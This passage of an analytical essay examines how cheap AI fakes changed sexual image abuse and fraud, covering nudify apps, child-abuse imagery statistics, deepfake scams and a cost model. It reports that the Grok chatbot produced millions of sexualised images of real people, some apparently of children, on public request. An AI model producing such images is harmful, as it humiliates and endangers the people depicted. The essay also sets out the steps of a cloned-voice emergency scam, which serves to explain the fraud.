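Blackmail was a crime whether or not the picture was genuine, so prosecutors didn't need a new law to charge people like the 1905 gang. Without a threat, an adult victim had to rely mostly on civil law, which had large gaps. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so a website that labeled its pictures as fakes had a good defence. Many of the fakes' makers were anonymous, and federal law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Most states banned "revenge porn" during the 2010s, but many of those laws covered only real images.

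In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban child pornography even when it wasn't legally obscene, because making it involves abusing a child. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to pictures that only appeared to show a minor, including ones made entirely by computer, and to altered pictures of real, identifiable children.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual pictures that only appeared to show a minor. It reasoned that no child had been abused to make them and that their link to any later abuse was too indirect. A separate ban on altering pictures of real children to make them look sexual survived because the challengers hadn't contested it. The court remarked that these altered pictures affect the interests of real children.

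The government had argued that if computer images became good enough, people caught with real abuse images would claim they were synthetic. The majority predicted instead that if virtual images were just as good, they would drive real ones off the market, because few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing real children. This hasn't happened. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken down, says that AI-made material is still a small share of what it handles. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders also train models on real abuse images and discuss using AI to disguise real victims. The court's forecast was never fully tested, though, because Congress banned obscene computer-made images of children in 2003, so they never became a legal substitute.

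Adults got comparable federal protection only in 2025, more than seven years after the first deepfakes. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers genuine images and digital forgeries, whether made with AI or Photoshop. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

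The act doesn't punish someone for making a fake and keeping it. It covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it leaves out a picture edited to show someone in a bikini. A forgery also counts only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a genuine picture, which is odd because the harm often doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

### From celebrities to classmates

Deeptrace found that nearly all the women shown on deepfake pornography sites in 2019 worked in entertainment. The software of the time needed many pictures of a face, and famous people had hundreds online. Famous faces also attracted an audience.

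"Nudify" tools removed both limits. The user uploads an ordinary photograph, and an image model replaces the clothing with a body it invents to fit the pose, lighting and skin tone. An early version, DeepNude, went on sale in June 2019 for $50 and worked only on women. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies spread. In 2020 Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, reported that a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. In a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they were interested in women they knew in real life.

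The tools have since become even easier to use. IWF reports that some newer models can make a convincing likeness of a particular child from a single picture, which used to require training an add-on for the model. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes a post on X inviting people to see their neighbour or "a girl you know" without clothes. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reports that the ten leading nudify sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, and that nine of them were still online in the EU when its ban on such tools took effect on 2 December. The number of visits doesn't show how many people used the sites or how many images they made, because one user may come back every day and another may leave without making anything.

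In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that local boys had used an app to make nude pictures of them from ordinary photographs. As recently as that spring, Habgood-Coote could say that making a deepfake wasn't as simple as pressing a button. A youth court later sentenced 15 of the boys to a year's probation.

American surveys suggest that this wasn't an isolated case. In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, reported that 15% of high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many students can know of the same picture, so the share who were victims could be much lower. When Thorn, a child-safety organisation, asked teenagers about their own experience, about one in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Colleagues and neighbours can use the same tools on adults, but there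 is much less data on workplaces than on schools.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social network. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the following nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

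Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 41% of these images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. The count included men and children as well as women, and underwear or swimwear was enough to qualify. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Given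 sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19 is also hard.

These are counts of images, not victims. The group didn't look at the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people, so the public images probably included fewer than three million sexual fakes. But neither estimate includes images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

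Requests show more directly what users wanted. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualised, compared with 66% of those about men. Requests about men were more often meant to humiliate in other ways, such as by dressing the man as a "terrorist".

Conger and colleagues compare the episode with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's 1.8 million images are about 40 times as many, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because videos were much harder to make, and a pornography forum probably would not have hosted many of Grok's bikini pictures. The speed is still remarkable, since the forum took years to build its collection.

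In mid-January, X stopped Grok's public account from making such pictures of real people, but the app and website kept making sexual content in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described more of this content in June. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok as a risk.

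### Why a known fake still hurts

Hardly anyone on X can have been deceived by these pictures, because Grok posted them from its own account in reply to public requests. The women in them objected anyway. On 5 January, one wrote "Immediately delete this" and said she hadn't given permission.

A sexual fake can humiliate someone by presenting her to an audience as a sexual object against her will. She also learns that somebody wanted to do this to her, which is frightening if he sits behind her in class. Neither effect depends on anyone believing the picture is real. Habgood-Coote thinks deepfake pornography is also dangerous to women as a group, because it spreads "sexist propaganda" whether or not anyone believes it is real.

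Realism still matters, because a parent or employer who comes across the picture may not know where it came from. If everyone knew how easy such pictures are to make, that would remove only the harm that comes from people believing they are real. It could also let a woman whose real photographs leaked call them fake and be believed. The Grok pictures caused distress even though very little of their harm came from people believing them.

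Blackmail works in a similar way. In simple terms, it pays a victim to give in if

(risk of publication if they refuse − risk if they pay) × cost of publication > the sum demanded.

Whether other people believe a fake affects only how much harm its publication does, and that harm can be serious even if nobody believes it. Blackmail can also work without any picture. In 2018, scammers sent bulk emails claiming to have filmed the recipients through their webcams while they watched pornography. Some recipients paid, although the scammers had no film.

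AI mainly helps blackmailers by removing the need to get a nude picture from the victim. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, has seen cases where a child refused to send a nude image and the offender then made one. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says that offenders used these fakes to demand more explicit images. IWF has heard from girls who were terrified that a blackmailer would send faked nudes to their parents or friends.

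Blackmail with sexual images, often called sextortion, has increased greatly, but AI is probably not the main cause. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day, 37% more than in 2024, and says that at least three dozen American boys have killed themselves after becoming victims. Many cases follow an older pattern, in which an offender with a fake account persuades a teenage boy to send a real picture. In Britain, boys were involved in 95% of the reports in IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. By contrast, 97% of the illegal AI images that IWF assessed in 2025 showed girls. If faked nudes were behind most of the increase, many more of the victims would probably be girls. These totals don't separate blackmail with fakes from blackmail with real pictures, so they can't show how common the newer method is.

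### How much of the growth is real?

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The number rose 22-fold between 2024 and 2025, but NCMEC's breakdown of the 2025 reports gives a very different impression.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
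| Abuse images that companies identified in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | Over 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | Over 3,000 |
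| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |

Amazon had been scanning public web images before training its models on them. It later reviewed its 1,098,047 reports by hand, found that 99.6% were false positives and retracted those. The remaining 4,376 reports were of confirmed abuse images from the public web.

Pfefferkorn complained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the press took Amazon's first 380,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images. Amazon said that none of the reports concerned such an image. The confusion lasted for months because NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which a company may tick for an AI-made picture, a user's written request or an old photograph in training data.

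Without Amazon's reports, the categories in the table add up to about 330,000, five times the total for 2024. The 2024 total may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and if NCMEC counted all of them as AI-related, everyone else's reports rose about ninefold. Some of that rise must come from companies looking harder. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made abuse images. That looks too confident given NCMEC's breakdown, but the breakdown supports her main point, since only about 7,000 reports clearly concerned users who had made or possessed such images.

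Poor detection can also hide growth. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-made images and videos in the reports from 2023 to 2025, but the companies that sent them had labeled only about 11,000 as AI.

IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have confirmed as abuse, which avoids false alarms like Amazon's, but its growth rate depends heavily on the unit:

- It found 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).
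- The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images.
- The number of videos rose by 26,385%, from 13 to 3,443.

All three can be correct. Together, the first and last imply that the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, as offenders took up video. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images. At the same pace, 2026 would end with around 12,600, about 80% more than in 2024, which is fast growth but less dramatic than the comparison with 2025 suggests.

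IWF's analysts search for material themselves, so more searching can raise the count. They record an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this, so better fakes are more likely to pass as photographs, which lowers the count. The figures also don't show how many children are affected, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

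Counts of people are better evidence of how many have suffered. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse images, which shows that the harm has occurred but is surely a small fraction of the total. In Britain, children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may not have been made with AI, and greater awareness of the reporting service could explain part of the rise.

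The largest figure comes from a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which IWF cites. It found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The researchers must have scaled this up from a sample, and a child may not know whether a picture exists or how someone made it. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. The survey of adults in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found 2.2%, so both studies suggest that the harm affects a few people in every hundred. Better scanning by technology companies can't have inflated either figure.

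### What a forecaster could have known

A forecaster in 2017 who looked at the four picture-editing technologies would have found sexual fakes in the records of three: darkroom compositing (the Chicago gang), press composites (the *Evening Graphic*'s sexualised pictures) and digital retouching (the celebrity fakes). The exception was Soviet retouching. Laplace's rule turns three out of four into a 67% probability that people would use the next technology to make sexual fakes. That estimate is too low, because Soviet retouching was a state monopoly, while the other three were open to people who wanted to make money or amuse themselves. The old cases also correctly suggested that most victims would be women and that some offenders would use the pictures for blackmail.

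The earlier cases were a poor guide to which women would be targeted. The Chicago gang and the hobbyists who posted celebrity fakes needed subjects whom many buyers or viewers would recognise. Someone who uses a nudify app can make pictures just for himself, so only he needs to recognise the subject, who may be a girl in his class. Nothing in the earlier cases suggested that schoolchildren would make sexual fakes as well as be victims of them. A forecaster might have predicted this by asking who would make such pictures if it took no skill, but that is an inside view rather than a forecast from earlier cases.

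We can learn even less about volume from the old cases, because the three-out-of-four count covers only whether the abuse occurred, not how often. This gap matters less for political fakes, which compete for limited attention, than for sexual fakes, which can do harm with hardly any audience. Ten thousand pictures of ten thousand different women can hurt all of them, even if each picture has only a few viewers, so the number of victims can keep rising as fakes get cheaper to produce.

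The celebrity fakes of the 1990s were probably the best available warning. People spent hours making them for no pay, so the demand already existed, and the work involved limited how many were made. Grok's output fits this explanation, since the number of images dropped sharply after X limited image-making by Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January.

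## Did cheaper impersonation bring more fraud?

Unlike the maker of a sexual fake, a fraudster usually earns nothing if the victim recognises the fake as fake. The closest precedents for fraud are letters, telephones, bulk email and robocalls, which let people contact strangers and pose as someone else.

Based on the record of bulk email, robocalls and bots, there was an 80% chance that scammers would adopt synthetic media, and they have. That forecast covered only adoption. It is harder to tell whether scammers now steal more than they would have without synthetic media.

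### Fraud by letter and telephone

In the "Spanish prisoner" swindle of the nineteenth century, the victim got a letter about a rich man in a Spanish jail, who offered a share of his hidden fortune to anyone who would pay for his release. Victims who paid soon heard of new obstacles and expenses. Eugène-François Vidocq, a criminal who became a Paris detective, described a French version in his memoirs and said that about 20 in every 100 letters got a reply. Somebody had to write each letter by hand, so the swindlers needed a high reply rate and had good reason to pick recipients who looked rich.

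By the early 2000s, telephone fraudsters in Japan were posing as relatives without any means of copying a voice. The caller said "It's me", waited for the victim to guess a name, then claimed to be a son or grandson who had crashed a car or lost his employer's money. Japanese police put losses from this and similar scams at about 28 billion yen in 2004. In 2009, after police and banks tightened controls on transfers at cash machines, losses were about a third of that. The fraudsters then sent people to collect cash in person, and by 2014 losses from a somewhat wider category of fraud were about double the 2004 figure.

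Robocalls automated the search for victims. From 2013, scammers threatened Americans with arrest over unpaid taxes, in live calls and recorded messages. Staff in call centres, many of them in India, then pressured the people who responded. More than 10,000 people paid. Complaints fell sharply after Indian police raided call centres near Mumbai in October 2016, which suggests that the gangs still needed staff despite automatic dialling.

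### What 350 million emails earned

Bulk email is the precedent with the best data. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. They changed the links in some of the messages to lead to their own imitation of an online pharmacy. They counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale but took no money.

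Lecture slides on *Spamalytics* put the number of pharmacy emails at 347,590,389 over 19 days. About 10,500 visitors came to the site, and 28 of them reached the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

Whether such a rate pays depends on the cost of sending:

profit per email = (chance of a sale × profit per sale) − cost of sending

The average order was worth nearly $100, and a spammer working on commission would keep about half. Firms that sent spam for a fee charged a little under $80 per million emails. To break even at that price, the spammer would need one sale per 610,000 emails, about 20 times the rate the researchers found. Paying a firm to send the whole batch would have cost more than $25,000 and earned the spammer about $1,400.

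The spam continued nonetheless. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since they could send spam very cheaply from other people's infected computers. From the roughly 1.5% of the network's output they had handled, the researchers estimated that the full campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. The same business would have needed at least one sale per 195 letters to break even by post, at 25 cents or more per item.

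The researchers warned others not to apply their conversion rate elsewhere, and with only 28 sales, chance could have made it a third higher or lower. The pharmacy emails also sold pills, whereas most fraud involves posing as someone. Storm's other messages are closer to that, and about 122 million of them were disguised as electronic greeting cards. These led to a program that the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. The harmless program ran on 541 computers, or one per 226,000 emails, a rate 55 times that of the pharmacy sales. Opening a greeting card is free and buying pills is not, so the disguise doesn't account for all of the difference.

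### How filters and payment controls changed the return

Spam filters reduce the chance that a message leads to a sale. The big webmail providers in the study filtered the spam very effectively, and 81% of the 40,864 sending computers appeared on one widely used blacklist. Of those listed only after they began sending, half were added within an hour and a half.

Spammers responded by varying the text, infecting new computers and sending more emails. If a filter stops nine emails in ten and sending is almost free, a spammer can reach as many people as before by sending ten times as many. The amount of spam can therefore grow greatly without creating more victims, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of AI fraud.

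Controls on payment are harder to get around. In 2011 a team that included several of the same researchers reported that three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods it tracked. A spammer can register a new web address in minutes, but finding another bank willing to take the business takes much longer.

The equivalent for bank transfers is to give banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review that found Britain's policies on these scams had reduced losses in their first year.

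### A cloned voice on the telephone

An emergency call with a cloned voice goes roughly like this:

1. The fraudster picks a target and finds the name of a child or grandchild, perhaps on social media.
2. They take a recording of the relative from a public video and clone the voice.
3. They ring the target, sometimes from a number that looks familiar.
4. The cloned voice says there has been a crash or an arrest. A supposed lawyer or police officer then takes over, before the target can ask many questions.
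5. The "lawyer" demands speed and secrecy, so that the target won't ring the relative.
6. The target makes a transfer, buys gift cards or hands cash to a courier.
7. The gang moves the money on before a bank can freeze it.

AI speeds up the research in step 1, does nearly all of step 2 and can increasingly handle the conversation in step 4. The Japanese gangs skipped step 2 because a crying voice on a bad line was enough for many victims. A voice clone should help most with targets who would have noticed the wrong voice. But it is only useful against the family of the person it imitates, while a caller who just says "It's me" can try anyone who has a grandson.

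Reported losses from these calls are small so far. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), puts 2025 losses from "distress" scams at just over $5 million. Many victims never report these scams, and a victim can't easily tell a cloned voice from a good mimic.

### The fake meeting at Arup

In January 2024 fraudsters used a fake video meeting to steal about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering firm. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, describes the method without naming the firm. An employee in Hong Kong got an email, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The police believe the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public recordings of the officer, so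 there was no live conversation. They gave the employee instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext, and sent further orders by instant message.

The money went to five local bank accounts. *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) reports that it was sent in 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. This was about a week after the fraudsters first contacted him. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

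The deepfake probably contributed to the fraud, because it came after the suspicious email and before the payments. The rest of the scheme was ordinary business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. A call to head office before the first transfer would have stopped the fraud.

Another gang had already committed a bigger fraud without AI. In 2015 and 2016 it contacted rich people and organisations in the name of France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked for secret help in paying ransoms for French hostages, much like the Spanish prisoner scam. For video calls, a gang member wore a silicone mask and sat in a mock ministerial office. Most targets refused, but a few paid a total of about €55 million. In 2020 a Paris court sentenced the ringleader, Gilbert Chikli, to 11 years in prison.

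A mask and some office furniture are a trivial expense when one success can bring in tens of millions, so cheaper fakes should make more difference to smaller thefts. In May 2024, fraudsters held a fake video conference of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of another company in Hong Kong and told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million (about US$500,000), a sum that might not have justified building a stage set.

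### Which steps still need people?

AI has made it much cheaper to write in the victim's language, copy a face or voice, and keep up many conversations at once. It has helped fraudsters less with the last step, where somebody has to receive the money and hide its origin. Gangs often use "money mules", who let stolen money pass through their accounts. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, 12,438 mules were disrupted in 2025.

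Some schemes even need a courier to collect gold or cash at the victim's door. The FBI received about 725 complaints about such scams in 2025, with total losses of $311.8 million. That is an average of about $430,000 per complaint, so a gang can afford to pay a courier well.

Organised gangs also still use large numbers of people to talk to their targets. The FBI says the criminal groups behind most cryptocurrency investment scams use trafficking victims in Southeast Asia as forced labour. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes an operation in April 2026 that closed at least nine centres. The gangs might need fewer people as AI improves, but evidently AI hadn't replaced these workers by then.

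Cryptocurrency has probably done more than AI to make the last steps easier, because it lets a victim send money abroad quickly and irreversibly without a mule's bank account. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. It can sometimes be traced, though. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced that the authorities had restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency.

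### Did total losses jump?

American losses have risen every year since 2020, but not suddenly. These are the totals that people reported to IC3, which include some cybercrime other than fraud:

| Year | Reported losses | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
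| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Reported losses grew fastest in percentage terms in 2021 and 2022, before most people had access to good chatbots or voice cloning, but the largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. AI may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but the figures in the table can be explained without it. People may also have become more willing to report fraud.

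In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Losses fell by 5% where the criminal made the payment, mostly with a stolen card or its details, but rose by 19%, to £576.4 million, where the victim was tricked into making it (Payment Expert, 2026). This rise may still be consistent with the review that credited British policy with reducing losses, because losses might have risen more without the new rules. The first year of those rules also began in October 2024, so it doesn't match the calendar year.

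Scammers in Singapore have access to the same AI, yet losses there fell. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports 37,308 cases in 2025, down from 51,501, and losses of S$913.1 million, down 17.9%. Losses fell again in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million from S$500.2 million a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

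The police attribute the decline to their own measures and those of banks, telephone companies and online platforms. In those six months the police disrupted 47,500 phone lines and investigated more than 2,900 mules and scammers, and banks introduced app notifications that show whether a call from the bank is genuine. Some of the decline may have had other causes, such as gangs moving to countries where fraud is easier. Still, it shows that losses don't have to rise as fakes get better.

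### How much of the loss is due to AI?

IC3 began tracking complaints related to AI in 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. The share varied a lot by type of crime:

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
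| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, which can make the figure too high. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading system" might mention AI even if the scammers used none, and such complaints could help explain why investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. When scammers did use AI, the whole loss goes into the total, even if they used it only to polish a few messages in a scam that lasted months.

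The definition can also make the figure far too low, because a victim who never suspects a fake has no reason to mention it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved. The 1% for business email compromise could mean that AI is rare in these crimes or that victims seldom notice it.

Hong Kong's figures have similar gaps. The legislator who prompted the 2024 reply cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold annual increase in deepfake scams there. The police had kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023 and had recorded three cases. The study may have counted failed attempts, which companies often don't report to the police. The police also knew of 21 deepfake videos of officials or celebrities, but had no reports of direct financial losses from them. In July 2026, when another legislator asked about blackmail with AI-generated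 material, the Hong Kong Government replied in *LCQ11* that the police kept no separate figures on it, because AI is a tool and not a separate category of crime.

That is a reasonable way to record crimes, but it leaves nobody able to say how much AI adds.

### Who gets cheated now?

A forecaster could have made any of three predictions from the older tools. Bulk email had hugely increased fraud attempts, so AI might sharply increase losses. Fraudsters still needed bank accounts and staff, so losses might instead rise more steadily. The Japanese gangs had switched from cash machines to couriers, so fraud might move to whichever victims and payment methods had the least protection.

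The official totals do not support the first prediction. The second fits the United States but not Singapore, and the American rise began too early for generative AI to be the main cause. The third has the best support, although the clearest change is in the kind of fraud, and there is less evidence about the victims.

In Britain, losses to impersonation scams and "CEO fraud", in which someone poses as the victim's boss, fell in 2025 to their lowest since comparable records began in 2020, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. A forecaster who had read about Arup would expect nearly the opposite. UK Finance attributes the falls to banks' investment in prevention and to better public awareness. It wants online platforms to do more about the other scams, since two-thirds of scams in which victims make the payment themselves begin online.

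The British pattern may not hold everywhere. In Singapore, cases of scammers impersonating government officials more than doubled in 2025, though losses from them then fell by 31.7% in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, losses from business email compromise nearly tripled, to S$57.3 million. The police mention "digital manipulation" among the methods but don't say how often fraudsters used it, and with only 262 cases, a few large thefts could account for much of the increase. In Singapore's most common scam, which needed no deepfake, sellers took payment for goods, most often Pokémon cards, and never delivered them.

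The evidence on age is also mixed. People over 60 accounted for about 37% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, up from about 29% in 2024. Their share of losses in AI-related complaints was similar, at 39%, so scammers using AI don't seem to have targeted them more than other scammers did. In Singapore, nearly two-thirds of victims in early 2026 were under 50, but older victims lost the most on average, S$42,347 each. Thieves choosing whom to telephone would still have good reason to pick people with savings, as Spanish prisoner swindlers did when choosing whom to write to.

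## What changes when fakes cost almost nothing and can be tailored to each person?

Generative AI made every kind of fake cheaper to make, but the effects varied widely. Sexual fakes multiplied, fraud losses rose in some countries and fell in others, and nobody has shown that a fake decided an election.

Ferrara (2024), in *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?*, argues that generative AI is a break with the past. He accepts that spam, false news and doctored pictures are old, but he thinks people without special skills can now make convincing fakes, produce customised ones in bulk and aim them at particular people far more easily than they could with Photoshop. He is right about the capabilities. But making fakes cheaper and easier to produce changes behaviour only if expense or difficulty was what stopped people, and aiming a message at one person helps only if it works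 better than sending everyone the same thing.

### When is a fake worth making?

For a faker who weighs costs against gains, an attempt pays when

*pV* > *c* + *d*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success would be worth to the faker, *c* is the production cost and *d* is the distribution cost, both per attempt. Cheaper production matters in proportion to its share of the total. If production is a tenth of the cost, making it free saves only a tenth.

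In a hypothetical example, a political fake meant for voters across a whole state costs $300 to make without AI, in line with Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate for the deceptive fakes of 2024. Getting it in front of enough voters costs another $20,000. If AI cuts the production cost to $1, the total falls from $20,300 to $20,001, or about 1.5%. For a sponsor who gives the fake a 1% chance of working, the payoff needed to break even falls from $2.03 million to just over $2 million, which would change hardly anyone's decision.

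A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague to look at by himself would once have needed perhaps $100 worth of Photoshop work, but a nudify tool makes one for ten cents. He has no audience to reach, so *d* is close to zero and his total cost falls by 99.9%. He is also nearly certain to get what he wanted. Such a picture used to be worth making only for someone who valued it at more than $100, but it is now worth making for anyone who values it at more than ten cents, including a schoolboy acting on a whim.

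This is probably the main reason sexual fakes and political fakes diverged. It also helps explain why the victims changed from celebrities to classmates, since a boy with a passing interest in a girl at school would not have spent an evening learning to edit photos.

The percentage drops in cost aren't enough to predict the number of fakes, which also depends on how many more people want one at the lower price. For example, AI has also cut the cost of faking a photograph of a garden shed by 99.9%, but there has been no surge in these fakes because few people want them.

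For political fakes, *d* is above zero even though anyone can post one for nothing, because a partisan's post mostly reaches followers who already agree with him and seldom reaches the people it is meant to affect. Fraud needs another term for the cost of receiving and hiding the stolen money, which AI has done little to reduce.

People disagree about whether Photoshop did so little damage to trust because fakes were hard to make or because fakers were punished. In the model, difficulty is part of *c*, and AI has removed it. Punishment is a separate deterrent that the inequality leaves out, and better software doesn't weaken it.

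### Where the model falls short

The model holds *p* fixed, but a better fake may be more likely to succeed. Suppose the sponsor of the political fake would gain $1.5 million from success. He won't pay $20,001 for a fake with a 1% chance of success, which is worth $15,000 to him, but he will if the chance rises to 2%, which makes it worth $30,000. That extra percentage point is worth about 50 times as much to him as the $299 that AI saved on production. But more realistic pictures may not raise *p* by much. In the experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger, a deepfake video deceived people about as often as plain text did.

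The model also treats each attempt separately, but a large number of fakes can overwhelm fact-checkers. A desk that can check 50 items a day can cover all the fakes if there are 40, but only 1% of them if there are 5,000. The damage would grow more slowly than the number of unchecked fakes, because a sensible desk checks the most popular items first and most of the others will have had few viewers.

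The most important assumption is that AI does not change *d*. If software agents could find the right audience, run the accounts and place the material, cutting *d* from $20,000 to $2,000, the total cost of the political fake would fall by 90%. It would then be much more like the sexual fake. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes AI as giving foreign operatives cheaper ways to both produce and spread deceptive messages. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that were used to ask ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and to manage interactions across several social networks. Such code helps only with the clerical part of distribution. Attention stays scarce, and if everyone's agents get better at placing messages, the cost of standing out may rise again.

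### What does propaganda cost to write?

The best-known attempt to estimate *c* is Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). He considered short social media posts of the kind that Russian "troll farms" paid people to write. He used job advertisements and press reports to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of about 44 cents per post. A language model could write one for about a cent or less at 2023 prices.

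Models then still produced a lot of unusable text, so Musser assumed that a person would check each draft. Roughly speaking, AI saves money when

*s* > 1/*u*,

where *s* is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post, and *u* is the share of drafts that are usable. If checking is four times as fast as writing, AI pays as soon as more than one draft in four is usable.

For example, someone who earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs 40 cents per post. If she instead checks a model's drafts, six times as fast as she writes, each check costs just under 7 cents. If the model adds a cent per draft and three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs about 10 cents. Musser averaged over wide ranges for these quantities and found a saving of about two-thirds at that level of reliability, or $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with an uncertainty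 range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. With a highly reliable model, the saving on content could reach 70%.

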